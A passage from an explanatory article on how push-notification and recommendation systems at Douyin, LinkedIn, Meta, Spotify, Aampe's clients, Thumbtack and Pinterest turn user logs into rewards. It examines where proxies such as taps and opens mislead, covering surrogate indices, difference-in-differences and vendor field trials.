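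The system can send a push notification, put a badge on the app's icon or do nothing. In one-week tests on 2% of LinkedIn's users, it raised sessions by 0.72% and cut volume by 1.68% compared with the conservative Q-learner, with no significant change in the click rate. Some of the gain may come from the new system's much richer description of the user's state. Ocejo and colleagues could not get a Q-learner to train stably on the same inputs.

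The companies that built these systems also tested them and wrote up the results, and they had little reason to publish failures. Like Duolingo's test, every test compared the system with another way of sending notifications rather than with sending none.

### Douyin's self-scheduling system

Douyin is a Chinese short-video app owned by ByteDance. In August 2026 a team made up mostly of ByteDance staff described its push system, STEPS, in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*. They report that it is fully deployed and that the app has over a billion users. STEPS, which as mentioned earlier chooses when to run next, builds on the decision transformer. Its return-to-go at time t is

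Rₜ = Σ (rⱼ⁺ − λ rⱼ⁻),

where the sum runs over the possible sending times j from t to the end of the period. The positive reward r⁺ is one point when the user becomes active and zero after that, so the system gains nothing more by pushing to someone who is already there. The negative reward r⁻ represents harm such as the user disabling notifications, and λ is the weight of that harm. The paper's example of a period is one day. On that reading, if tonight's push leads someone to disable notifications next week, the harm falls outside the sum.

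The system has three components, which the paper calls agents. The *planning agent* takes the user's state and the desired return, and outputs the time until the system should next consider a push. It estimates the probability that this gap should be longer than each of 100 boundaries, multiplies each probability by the distance from the previous boundary, and adds the results. With only three boundaries, at one, two and four hours, and probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the gap would be 1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.6 hours. The real boundaries are closest together for short gaps, because the difference between 10 and 40 minutes matters far more to a user than the difference between 10 and 10.5 hours.

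When that time comes, the *execution agent* decides whether to send a push or wait. Its *critic* is a network that estimates the value of each action using the Bellman equation, and training gives more weight to actions with high estimated values. An earlier version learned directly from the returns in the logs. In live tests, its advantage jumped at first and then faded to almost nothing, while the Bellman version's advantage kept growing before it levelled off.

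The planning agent has no critic. ByteDance's engineers found that a critic could improve the best achievable performance but was harder to tune and "may easily suffer from reward hacking under high-noise conditions". *Reward hacking* here means that the policy exploits errors in the critic's estimates to score well without earning the reward. The planning agent's data are noisy because many other things happen between its choice of a time and the user's response. The paper presents this as a practical observation, without an experiment to test it. The observation also concerns only errors in estimating the proxy, so even a perfect critic would not show whether the proxy is good for users.

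The *filtering agent* is a small network that imitates the execution agent and rejects unpromising requests before the computationally intensive ranking of videos begins. Fixed rules also block any push for some minutes after the previous one, or after the user has been active. Filtering mainly saves computing power, and accounts for most of the system's 79.42% reduction in computing use.

In a 14-day live test, STEPS raised the number of active days by 0.2843% compared with Douyin's previous system, which planned each user's notifications a day ahead. The number of users who disabled push notifications fell by 1.9089%. The planning agent accounted for more than half of each improvement. It reduced the share of pushes that came within 20 minutes of the previous one by 35.93% and lengthened the median gap between pushes by about a quarter.

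Fewer disabled permissions are better evidence about user welfare than a higher open rate, because disabling notifications takes some effort and people seldom do it by accident. But the return that STEPS is trained to maximise already counts disabled permissions as a harm, so the result mainly shows that STEPS is good at what its engineers trained it to do. In an analysis of the Bellman method, the share of users who got more than 30 pushes a day fell by 9.30%, so some users were still getting more than 30.

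### The price of annoyance

The weight λ sets how many active days it takes to offset one disabled permission. During training, STEPS draws λ at random between 0 and 1, so that the network learns how the best action depends on it. Engineers can then change λ in the running system without retraining. Suppose a late-night push to 1,000 users makes 20 more of them active and leads 30 to disable notifications, and each event counts as one point before weighting. The push then scores 20 − 30λ. The system sends it if λ is 0.5, which gives a score of 5, but not if λ is 0.8, which gives −4.

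Now suppose that the same push wakes the children of another 200 users, who are annoyed but don't change their settings. They add nothing to r⁻, so their contribution to the penalty stays zero however large λ is. A higher λ may still protect them incidentally, if the messages that wake children also lead other people to disable notifications. It gives no protection against messages that annoy users without leading anyone to disable notifications. Marta, for example, might put up with streak warnings because the same permission lets her tutor's messages through.

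Such cases may be common. *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016), a study of people who spent 24 hours without push notifications, notes that phone users rarely change their notification settings. Of 22 participants who said afterwards that they intended to suppress notifications, about 13 were still doing so two years later. The day without notifications had apparently shown them that they preferred fewer than their earlier settings allowed. The study is small and ten years old, but it suggests that counting disabled permissions misses some people who would, on reflection, want fewer messages.

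Even when annoyance does show up, the operator decides how much weight it gets. *Dynamic Learning of Sequential Choice Bandit Problem under Marketing Fatigue* (2019) models a platform that incurs a penalty c whenever a user leaves, and suggests reading c as the cost of acquiring a new user. If so, a platform that finds a cheaper way to advertise should accept losing more users, even though its messages are just as annoying as before. The STEPS paper likewise describes λ as a way to trade off positive and negative business effects.

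A system that plans further ahead still counts only opens. Suppose Marta's weak messages irritate her, but she never turns notifications off and opens the strong ones as often as before. The 1% risk then falls to zero, and so does the threshold for sending a message, whatever the discount factor. The system sends her a weak message whenever it has nothing better, whether it plans for a week or a year.

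## How user responses become a reward

The bandits and planners described so far are given a reward, but in a real app engineers have to build it from an *event log*, a list of time-stamped entries such as "finished a lesson" or "looked at the prices". Abboud and colleagues published the method behind their commercial system. The method first turns whatever a user does around the time of a message into one number.

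### From a log to one number

The operator first picks a *goal event*, such as a purchase. Every other event e gets a weight that depends on how well it predicts the goal:

wₑ = ln [P(e | goal) / P(e | no goal)].

The numerator is the probability of the event when the goal follows within a fixed period, and the denominator is its probability when the goal does not follow. Suppose the goal of Marta's course is for users to book paid tutoring sessions, and its logs give these invented figures.

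| Event | Before a booking | Otherwise | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapped a message | 30% | 15% | 0.69 |
| Finished a lesson | 60% | 20% | 1.10 |
| Looked at tutors' prices | 40% | 2% | 3.00 |
| Opened the refund page | 1% | 4% | −1.39 |

Taps are twice as common when a booking follows as when none does, so the reward for a tap is ln 2, or about 0.69. The reward for an event that is equally common in both cases is zero.

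These weights reflect how well each response predicts a booking, which doesn't show that prompting the response leads to more bookings. People look at tutors' prices because they are already thinking of booking a tutor. A message that gets people to view prices out of curiosity earns the same three points, even if none of them books.

Operators can adjust the rewards by labelling each event positive, negative or irrelevant. Aampe, the company behind the system, asks for these labels in its documentation page *Event Types* so that the software can account for "what matters most to your business". The labels are important for unsubscribes because heavy users, who do more of everything, may book more sessions and also unsubscribe from more emails. The formula alone would then give unsubscribing a positive weight.

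The choice of goal also shapes what the system can learn. In *Choosing Target Events for Agentic Learning*, Wheeler advises Aampe's clients against general goals that a user completes only once, such as linking a bank account, because the software then can't distinguish a lack of interest from a lack of opportunity. This is sensible advice for training, but many of the things people want from an app are goals they complete only once. Marta wants to manage in Lisbon, and once she can, she may no longer need the course. Booking sessions is a better training goal because she can do it repeatedly.

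Events also count for less the further they are from the message. Say that their weight halves every 12 hours, and that the system compares the 24 hours before a message with the 24 hours after it. Marta gets her streak warning at 8.40 in the evening, taps it at 8.52, finishes a lesson at 9.10 and looks at tutors' prices at 8.40 the next morning. Her score after the message is

0.69 × 0.99 + 1.10 × 0.97 + 3.00 × 0.50 = 3.25.

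In the 24 hours before it, all she had done was finish a lesson at nine the previous evening, which gives 1.10 × 0.25 = 0.28. Her score has risen by 2.97.

Some of this rise might have happened anyway. The system therefore subtracts the change among similar users who got no message, a method called *difference-in-differences*:

ΔY = (Y after − Y before, with message) − (Y after − Y before, without).

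Suppose it finds three such users. Two of them did their lessons at the same times as Marta on both evenings, so their scores rose by 1.07 − 0.28 = 0.79. The third skipped the second lesson, and his score fell by 0.28. The average change is 0.43, which makes the estimated effect of the message 2.97 − 0.43 = 2.54. Abboud and colleagues look for a set of near neighbours as a compromise, because one person's unusual evening could greatly change the result if the system used only the closest match, and using everybody would mean comparing Marta with people quite unlike her.

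According to *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*, matching on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings but creates it in others through *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusual values to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose the system messages keen users after one quiet day and matches them with users who are quiet every day. The keen users would have come back anyway, so the comparison would overstate the message's effect.

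The last step turns ΔY into a success or a failure so that the system can use the Beta-Bernoulli model. Abboud and colleagues don't give the cut-off. If it is zero, an effect of 2.54 counts the same as one of 0.01, so the system can favour the wrong message. For example, one message might raise activity by 0.1 for 60% of users and lower it by 1 for the rest, while another raises it by 1 for half of users and lowers it by 0.1 for the other half. The first message has more successes, even though it reduces activity on average and the second increases it.

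Even after subtracting the change among other users, the system can also reward a message that achieved nothing but a tap. Suppose Marta never looks at the prices, and all the similar users do the same lesson at the same time without a message. Her score rises by 1.47 and theirs by 0.79. The remaining 0.68 comes from her tap on the notification, which the others couldn't make because they didn't get one. The system would record a success, although she otherwise spent the evening as she would have without the message. An operator could prevent this by labelling taps irrelevant, but Aampe recommends clicks as "great positive events".

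The time weights increase a message's reward even when the message only gets a user to do a lesson sooner. If a warning moves Marta's lesson from 8.40 the next morning to 9.10 that evening, the lesson's contribution rises from 0.55 to 1.07, although she does no more lessons.

### Why a likely click can be a wasted message

A simpler system skips the comparison with other users and only predicts clicks. Instagram used to do this for its daily digest, a notification that lists stories waiting for the user. According to a Meta engineering post, a model predicted how likely each person was to click, and the system dropped the notification if the probability was too low. The average click rate rose significantly, but many of the digests went to people who used Instagram often and would have seen the stories anyway.

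The problem is easy to reproduce with invented figures. Ana clicks on 30% of her digests. She opens Instagram on 98% of the days when she gets one and on 97% of the days when she doesn't. Ben clicks on only 8% of his, but he opens Instagram on 26% of days with a digest and 20% of days without. A click model prefers Ana. The incremental effect, which Meta defines as

u = P(active | send) − P(active | drop),

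is one percentage point for Ana and six for Ben.

To estimate u, Meta ran an experiment in which the system dropped each eligible digest with 50% probability. It then trained a neural network on the results to predict u for each user, and sent digests only to those with the highest predictions. Meta reports that this reduced volume substantially compared with the click model and caused no decline in engagement, but gives no figures for either. It also claims that the user experience improved, without reporting any measurement of it.

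Spotify has published figures for a similar change, though for recommendations on the app's home screen rather than messages. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on users who saw a recommendation and on others from whom Spotify had withheld it at random. Simply subtracting one group's streaming rate from the other's would be misleading, because Spotify credits a recommendation with a stream only if it follows within minutes or hours, but gives users without the recommendation two days to find the music themselves. If 30% stream an album soon after a recommendation and 40% find it within two days without one, the difference of −10 points doesn't mean that the recommendation discouraged anyone from listening. Instead of subtracting the rates, Spotify shows a recommendation only if the user is likely to play it when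 shown and unlikely to play it otherwise.

In a two-week test on millions of users, this rule cut recommendations by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37% (95% confidence interval −0.86% to +0.21%), and Spotify's checks on listener satisfaction showed no significant change. The 7.1% depends on thresholds that Spotify sets to meet a target reduction, and a stricter threshold would have removed more recommendations. It therefore doesn't support the inference by Vlontzos and colleagues that about 93% of the recommendations were already bringing people something they would not have found otherwise.

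Messages that change nothing still interrupt people, so removing them is probably good for users by most standards. But the incremental effect only measures whether a message changes behaviour, and people may not welcome the change. Ben might open Instagram on one day in five because he has resolved to use it less. A system that targets incremental effect will move digests from Ana to him because they can draw him back. Similarly, according to *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, Douyin's push system lets more pushes through to normally heavy users who have not yet opened the app that day, most of all in the evening. These pushes are badly timed for anyone trying to take the evening off.

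### What the log leaves out

Suppose Marta gets a reminder on three evenings in a row and responds to none of them. On Monday she had already decided to practise later and was happy to see the reminder. On Tuesday it irritated her, and on Wednesday she never saw it. The log records all three evenings as no response.

Some messages go unseen because of how phones normally handle notifications. *AWARE* (2025), a paper on emergency warnings, notes that a sleeping Android phone may hold back ordinary notifications, that Google's delivery service may drop messages if the phone has been offline for a long time, and that Apple's may merge several into one. An operator that counts every sent message when measuring responses will therefore mistake some delivery failures for a lack of interest.

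Aampe's *Event Scoring for AI Decisioning Agents* describes silence as "a gap to fill rather than a verdict". If a user doesn't respond to five messages, the software treats this as a sign that it hasn't found the right one yet, and keeps sending more. That is reasonable if she hasn't seen the messages or if they were about the wrong thing, but she also gets a sixth if she saw all five and wanted them to stop.

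Few users complain explicitly. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), about 60% of roughly 7,600 users of a video service reported at most one in every thousand videos they had seen, and over 95% reported at most one in a hundred. Reporting a video takes several taps, and many people may skip what they dislike instead.

Unsubscribing is also rare after any single message, but the losses add up. If each daily message leads one user in a thousand to switch off notifications, about 31% of users will have done so after a year. Survey data on news alerts suggests that this scale is realistic. In *Phone users, bombarded by news alerts, are switching them off, study shows*, Cooban reports that 79% of respondents to a global Reuters Institute survey got no news alerts in a typical week. Of these, 43% (about a third of everyone surveyed) had actively disabled the alerts because they found them too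 frequent or not useful.

When a user leaves, the system logs the departure against the most recent message. With a 24-hour window, that message receives the entire penalty, even if the user was already fed up after the previous forty. The earlier messages keep whatever credit they earned.

In the first experiment in *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016), a Danish charity emailed about 17,000 recent donors to ask for money and sent some of them a reminder a week later. The reminder increased donations but also substantially increased unsubscriptions. An operator that rewarded only donations would have counted the reminder as a success. Counting unsubscriptions too would still miss the many annoyed people who never leave.

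Their second experiment, with 43,000 previous donors, tested why people stay on a list. Significantly fewer donors unsubscribed when told to expect only one email in the next three months than when told to expect about one a month. Telling them instead that a sponsor would add to donations made the following month also reduced unsubscriptions, though the evidence was weaker. People evidently weigh the annoyance they expect against the chance of missing something, and put up with a good deal of it if they expect something worthwhile.

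From these choices, Damgaard and Gravert estimated that a reminder cost a recipient who didn't donate the equivalent of $2.35, while the charity gained $0.18 per reminder after allowing for lost subscribers. The $2.35 estimate depends heavily on their model, in which people plan rationally and find every email equally annoying. It also concerns appeals for money, which can make people feel guilty in a way that a reminder to do a language lesson may not. Still, the experiments show why a low unsubscribe rate is weak evidence that users like the messages.

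Positive responses are ambiguous too. A finished lesson is worth 1.10 points whether Marta was glad of it or later wished she had gone to bed. The operator can label some signs of regret, such as a cancelled order, as negative events, but most regretted visits leave no such sign. The reward can even favour regretted visits. If people who browse late at night book more sessions, late-night browsing gets a higher weight, whether or not they regret it the next morning.

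### Three trials by the system's vendor

Aampe has published three field trials of this system, and all the authors worked for the company. None of the trials measured user welfare, whether by asking people how they felt, finding out what they wanted on reflection, or checking whether they were better off. In each trial, the control group kept getting the client's usual rule-based messages, so the results compare two ways of sending messages.

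Abboud and colleagues ran the first for three weeks on 6.4 million users of a ride-hailing and food delivery app. For the app's three shopping and booking features, the share of users who completed a transaction rose by 0.07 to 0.48 percentage points (99% confidence intervals). The value of the transactions rose by 14% to 43% for two of the features, while the interval for the third just included zero.

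The treatment group got the system's push notifications on top of the usual ones, so part of the gain may come from sending more messages rather than choosing them better. The published comparison pairs users who got at least one of the system's messages with control users who had a similar estimated chance of getting one, instead of comparing the two randomised groups directly. Users' own activity triggered the in-app messages, so anyone who got one was already using the app. The pairing has to correct for that, and it can do so only as far as the recorded features allow.

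*Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) reports an 11-month trial at a delivery app, covering about 8.8 million people who had not used the app for some time. An agentic personalisation system handled messaging for 90% of them, and the other 10% got the usual messages. Marketing staff kept adding and refining content for the first four months. For the next seven, the system ran without them, using a fixed library of content.

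| Change compared with usual messages | Active phase | Passive phase |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a direct open from a push | +65.3% (±1.31) | +57% (±0.11) |
| Days with any engagement | +2.8% (±0.19) | +2.4% (±0.21) |
| Days with a conversion | +0.3% (±0.24) | +0.2% (±0.27) |

The system was much better at getting people to open notifications than at getting them to order. In the passive phase, the margin of error for its effect on conversions included zero. A business might still value a 0.3% gain across millions of customers, and in one category that mattered to the company, conversion days rose by 1.2% in the active phase. But anyone who judged the system by direct opens would overestimate its effect on orders by a factor of about 200.

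Some of the extra opens probably replaced visits that people would have made anyway. If direct opens accounted for 10% of engaged days under the usual messages, a 65.3% rise would add 6.5 direct-open days per 100 engaged days. Engaged days rose by only 2.8 per 100, so more than half of the extra opens would have fallen on days when the user would have been active anyway. Jeunen and colleagues don't report the actual share. If it was about 4%, every extra open could have come on a day that would otherwise have had no activity.

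The advantage over the usual messages rose while marketers were active, stayed level for the first four months of the passive phase, and declined towards the end despite seven further months of data. Jeunen and colleagues conclude that the system can preserve gains for months on its own, but that people are still needed to keep the content fresh. Both conclusions are plausible, but the trial doesn't rule out other explanations. No group had marketers active throughout, so something other than their absence may have caused the decline. There was also no group in which the system stopped learning, and a system like that might have preserved the gains equally well.

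In *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging*, Jeunen and Wheeler (2026) report a trial in a tax-filing app that split 6.4 million users equally between the system and the usual rule-based campaigns for two months before a national deadline. The system's emails led to 21% fewer unsubscribes than the rule-based emails, after adjusting for how many messages people received. Of the three trials, this is the most encouraging result for users.

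Jeunen and Wheeler attribute the improvement partly to the system learning when not to send messages. But they also say that lower volume did not cause it and that message frequencies were stable, so better timing or content seems more likely. The data also include several unsubscribes for some users, possibly because of faulty logging. Jeunen and Wheeler consider the result reliable for the whole population but not for individuals.

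Users who got the system's messages also filed earlier, especially between three weeks and one week before the deadline. The other group had caught up by the deadline, so the messages changed when people filed, with no reported lasting increase in how many did. The system's reward encouraged this result by giving credit for earlier filing. Filing early may spare users a last-minute rush or bring a refund sooner, but the trial measured neither. The company gets a more even workload and fewer bottlenecks in customer support.

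## When a fast signal stands in for a slow outcome

Marta's course earns money when people book tutoring sessions, and many bookings come days or weeks after the message that prompted them. That is too late for the bandit to use, so it learns from what people do the same evening. Medical researchers have a similar problem. A trial of a heart disease drug may take years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers measure cholesterol in the meantime.

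In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for trusting such a substitute. As Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) summarise it in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, the treatment and the outcome must be independent given the surrogate. With A for the action, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, this means

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S).

For the course, this means that once the operator knows how someone responded on the first evening, knowing which message they got must not improve its forecast of whether they will book. If 5% of people who open one message go on to book, 5% of those who open any other message must book too.

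### How more opens can bring fewer bookings

The surrogate paradox, seen earlier with the alarming reminder, can occur when a proxy fails this criterion. Suppose the course tests two messages on similar groups of users.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who open it | 10% | 20% |
| Openers who book | 5% | 2% |
| Non-openers who book | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| All users who book | 0.95% | 0.80% |

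When message A is sent to 100,000 users, 10,000 open it. Of these, 500 book, as do 450 of the users who don't open it. When message B is sent to the same number of users, 20,000 open it, but only 400 openers and 400 non-openers book. Openers are ten times as likely as non-openers to book with A and four times as likely with B, so opening strongly predicts booking with both messages. But a bandit rewarded for opens will choose B, which produces 150 fewer bookings per 100,000 users than A.

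Message B might have a vague subject line, such as "A tutor is waiting for you", that curious people open even though they don't want a tutor. An open would then mean something different depending on the message.

### Combining several signals

A single measurement rarely meets Prentice's criterion. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang therefore proposed combining several of them into a *surrogate index*, in work that first circulated in 2016. The index is a forecast of the long-term outcome,

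Ỹ = E[Y | S, X],

where S now stands for all the early measurements and X for what the operator knew about the user beforehand. The operator fits this forecast on historical data that include the outcome. It then calculates Ỹ for everyone in a new experiment and compares the averages for the different messages.

Adding more measurements can correct the forecast in the example. If the historical data contain equal numbers of A and B messages, 3% of all openers book. An index based on opens alone predicts booking rates of 0.75% for A and 1.00% for B, which ranks them in the wrong order. Suppose that half of A's openers look at the tutors' prices but only a fifth of B's do, that one in ten of those who look at prices books, whichever message they got, and that no other openers book. An index that also includes price views predicts 0.95% for A and 0.80% for B, which are the correct rates.

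Besides random assignment of the messages, the method needs two assumptions. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set of early measurements, and it is usually justified by arguing that the action affects the outcome only through them. *Comparability* means that the relation between the early measurements and the outcome is the same in the old data and the new. If the course had only ever sent message A, an index based on opens would treat every open as a 5% chance of a booking and predict a 1.4% booking rate for B. Yang and colleagues give a similar example from newspapers. If only devoted subscribers read a certain section until an offer persuaded casual readers to look at it too, reading that section would predict loyalty less well than before.

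Unobserved differences between users can make price views a misleading surrogate for bookings, even if a message affects bookings only through price views. Suppose that keen users look at the prices whichever message they get, and that message A also gets lukewarm users to look. Lukewarm users then make up more of the people who looked after receiving A, so a smaller share of that group books. Yang and colleagues warn that these hidden differences also make the obvious test of surrogacy unreliable. That test checks whether the message still predicts the outcome after adjusting for the surrogates.

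### Choosing well with the wrong numbers

An operator that only has to choose a message needs only a weaker condition. Let τ(x) be the true difference in the long-term outcome between two actions for users with features x, and let τ̃(x) be the corresponding difference in the surrogate index. Yang and colleagues prove that choosing actions by the index gives the best policy if τ̃(x) and τ(x) have the same sign for every pair of actions and every kind of user, a condition they call *sign preservation*.

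Suppose the tutors raise their prices, and every group of users books a fifth as often as before. Comparability fails, and the old index still predicts 0.95% for A and 0.80% for B when the true rates are 0.19% and 0.16%. Its forecasts are five times too high, but it still chooses A. An error in the index costs something only if it changes the choice, and the average loss is

E[τ(x) · 1{wrong action for x}],

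where τ(x) is now the true advantage of the best action over the one chosen, and the second factor is 1 for users who get the wrong action and 0 for everyone else. If the index picks the wrong message for a tenth of users and each mistake lowers the chance of booking by 0.15 percentage points, the average loss is 0.015 points.

Sign preservation allows the index to be badly wrong about the sizes of effects, but the index must get the sign right for every group, including in comparisons with sending nothing. Sign preservation is not enough if the operator can contact only some of its users, as in the earlier choice between writing to Marta and writing to Tom. Yang and colleagues note that their method applies directly only if there is essentially no limit on how many people can get the treatment.

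Yang and colleagues tested the method at *The Boston Globe*, which partly funded the research. In August 2018, the newspaper emailed 806 of its roughly 45,000 digital subscribers, offering them a rate of $4.99 a week instead of $6.93 for the next eight weeks. The index that stood in for long-term revenue used each subscriber's revenue over six months and the number of articles they read in each of 20 sections of the website. After 18 months, the researchers compared the discount policy based on this index with one based on the revenue received by then. The two policies agreed on 72% of subscribers. The index-based policy earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, but the 95% confidence interval ran from $24 less to $5 more.

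Policies that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving no discounts, and neither did a policy based on an index built from the first month alone. The discount lasted eight weeks, so first-month data could not show how people would react when the price went back up. An operator that judges a voucher or free trial before it expires will have the same problem.

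Yang and colleagues estimate that two such experiments will gain $4–5 million over three years, but this projection relies on the index itself. The outcome is also revenue, which is the same whether a subscriber reads the paper every morning or has forgotten to cancel.

### Thumbtack's backwards reward

Lee and colleagues at the online marketplace Thumbtack deliberately created a surrogate paradox to see which checks would detect it. In artificial data, they gave five messages true conversion rates evenly spaced from 10% to 30%. The proxy was the conversion plus random noise and a bonus for each message, which was largest for the worst message. The rank correlation between the proxy and the outcome was +0.77 across users, but −1.0 across the messages' averages, so the proxy ranked the messages in exactly the wrong order. A policy that maximised the proxy settled on the worst message and got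 50% fewer conversions than choosing at random.

In a control version, the bonuses favoured the better messages instead. The correlation across users was +0.80, almost the same as before, but the correlation across messages was +1.0 and the policy found the best message. The correlation across users therefore barely distinguished the harmful proxy from the helpful one.

Lee and colleagues also produced the paradox in public data on forest types, using a common adjustment that gives rare types more weight in a classifier. At a moderate setting, choosing by the classifier's confidence was 27% less accurate than always guessing the most common type, although the correlation across individual cases was +0.32. They present this as an argument for comparing averages across arms. But the correlation across arm averages was also positive at this setting, at +0.21, and turned negative only with a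 stronger adjustment. A proxy can rank most options roughly correctly and still rank a bad one first, and the learner will choose that one.

The company's live push system used a same-day signal as its reward. Users who gave this signal were more likely to convert within 30 days, but across about five message variants, the correlation between the signal and conversion was around −0.8. The reward therefore favoured the variants that converted worst. Measuring the signal over a longer period reversed the correlation. The evidence is thin, since two unrelated rankings of five variants would have a correlation of −0.8 or lower about 7% of the time. Lee and colleagues treat the result as a warning sign and say the test was underpowered.

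A reward also has to arrive often enough for the bandit to learn from it. Lee and colleagues compared two rewards that favoured the same policy, one recorded after every event and the other after only a tenth of them. A learner trained on the complete log found the best policy with either reward, so the two were equal on a single offline score. When the learner went through the log step by step, the frequent reward was ahead by 50 percentage points in the early stages. After 18,000 rounds on artificial data from an independent toolkit, the learner with the frequent reward had closed about three quarters of the gap between random choice and the best policy, compared with about two fifths for the learner with the rare reward.

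This gives operators a reason to prefer shallow signals, because taps are far more common than bookings. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing the most frequent reward among those that rank the messages in the right direction. Delay also matters. In their simulations, a bandit whose reward arrived after 14 days had not settled on a good policy within 60 days. A larger user base helps to detect smaller effects, but it does not shorten the wait for a 30-day outcome.

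The company then used the reward that these checks favoured in a new bandit with five push messages, while 10% of traffic still got messages at random. Replaying the data from this random traffic showed that a one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. Including app sessions in the reward roughly tripled the share of users who gave a usable signal, without changing the policy. In the one user segment where the messages clearly differed, the trained policy matched users to messages 43% better than random assignment did, though Lee and colleagues call this finding exploratory.

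The test showed no effect on the main business result. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages being too similar in the segment that produced most conversions. That explanation is plausible, but it also weakens their finding about the one-day reward, since the ranking of nearly identical messages after 25 days could largely be chance. They did not randomly assign users to bandits with the old or new reward, which would have shown directly whether the choice of reward mattered.

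### Learning from half a result

A learner can also use parts of the slow outcome as they come in. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for podcast recommendations at Spotify. Its reward is the number of days on which a listener engages with a new show during the 60 days after discovering it. After ten days, the system already has ten of the 60 daily results.

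For each show, the learner starts with a joint probability distribution, based on earlier shows, for average engagement on each of the 60 days, including how strongly the days are correlated. If earlier shows with a strong first week usually had a strong second month, good early figures for a new show raise the estimates for its later days and make them less uncertain. The learner then uses Thompson sampling, drawing a possible 60-day course of engagement for every show and recommending the one with the highest total.

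The same calculation works for messages. Suppose the users who received each of the course's earlier messages practised on 8 days of the following month on average, with a standard deviation of 3 days between messages. The figures for the first week have a correlation of 0.8 with those for the month. A new message does one standard deviation better than average in its first week, among so many users that sampling error is negligible. The learner now expects

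8 + 0.8 × 3 = 10.4 days,

with a standard deviation of 3 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 1.8 days. Ten times as many users in the first week would leave that 1.8 unchanged, because it reflects how much the rest of the month can still differ. Thompson sampling therefore continues to explore. A learner that took the first week as a perfect surrogate would soon be certain of an answer that might be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues use V, the *value of progressive feedback*, to measure how much a learner can infer about the final reward from early results. They prove an upper limit on the learner's regret that is e^(−V) times the limit for a learner that waits for complete results. In this example, before any month is complete, V is ½ · ln(3²/1.8²), or about 0.51, so the limit is 60% of the limit for the learner that waits. If the learner could infer nothing about the month from the first week, V would be zero and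 using early results would not lower the limit.

In 8.77 million listening histories, the method's forecasts were fairly accurate after 10 days. Zhang and colleagues report that a large live test showed significant benefits and that Spotify now uses the approach in production. Its advantage over a fixed proxy is that the learner eventually sees the complete reward and can correct its forecast.

The starting belief, though, assumes that new items resemble old ones, which is another form of the comparability assumption. If the course had only ever sent friendly reminders and then tried an alarming one, a jump in lessons in the first week would raise the learner's forecast for the whole month, even if many users were about to leave. The full month's data would reveal that error, but an error about welfare would show up only if the operator paid to measure welfare, for example by surveying a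 limited number of users. Zhang and colleagues say they aim for long-term satisfaction, but their reward counts days of listening.

### When an effect doesn't behave like a habit

A surrogate index is fitted to how ordinary behaviour develops over time, and using it means assuming that the effects of an experiment will develop in the same way. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, tested the assumptions behind the index on data from 196 experiments at the food-delivery company DoorDash. They used the results from the first 20 days to predict those on day 55.

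An invented example shows why this can go wrong. Suppose customers who place one more order than average in the first three weeks place 0.8 more in a later period, because they like ordering in. If a promotion brings forward an order that people would have placed anyway, the extra early order might be followed by no extra orders later. The index would still predict 0.8 extra later orders from the promotion.

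Hartog and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict both the later outcomes of untreated customers and the later effects of the experiments, then tested whether the two needed different coefficients. If surrogacy and comparability both held and the relation was linear, the coefficients should have been the same. They clearly differed (p = 0.000023). The test can't show which assumption failed, and a non-linear relation could also have produced this result. Even so, the result is strong evidence against assuming that an early gain will last as long as an existing habit.

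Hartog and colleagues' alternative treats each past experiment as one data point and predicts the long-term effect directly from the early effects. It uses only past experiments whose early effects resemble those of the new one. On the DoorDash data, the method was more accurate than forecasting the treated and untreated groups separately and subtracting. They had only daily averages for each group, so they could not compare it with a surrogate index built from individual users' data. The method also needs a large stock of experiments that ran long enough to show the outcome, which few companies have.

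Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that standard surrogate methods estimate the long-term effect of a short treatment, which is a further difficulty if the treatment continues after the test. Such a method would use a two-week test of streak warnings to predict how the course's users will be doing in three months if the warnings stop after the test, but the course plans to keep sending them. Later warnings may work less well as the novelty fades, or better as people get used to them, and the two-week data won't show either change.

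Huang and colleagues instead forecast one period at a time, using each period's measurements and the continuing treatment to predict the next period's measurements. In two experiments at the messaging app WeChat, each with more than a million users, this method reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasting methods. The method still requires each period's measurements to capture everything about earlier treatment that affects later periods.

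### Pinterest's search for better signals

Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, has built rewards from behaviour that predicts whether people come back. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and the researchers looked for behaviour on a single day that predicted this change. Given one user who became active and one who didn't, their model picked out the one who did 65–70% of the time.

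Several obvious signals were misleading. When Wang and colleagues ranked each day against the user's own history, clicking on Pins was associated with returning later. But when they measured clicks per Pin seen, relative to what was normal for that user, more clicking was associated with a lower chance of returning. The raw count apparently reflected how much people browsed. Saving Pins and exploring related ones were associated with returning under both methods. These patterns are all observational, so they don't show that getting someone to save a Pin makes them more likely to return.

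The main new reward is a discounted sum of the valuable actions that follow a recommendation in the same session, as in reinforcement learning. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and one point per action, a save at the first step and a download at the third give 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. A click followed by no valuable action adds nothing to this reward, although the ranking model still counts immediate responses as well.

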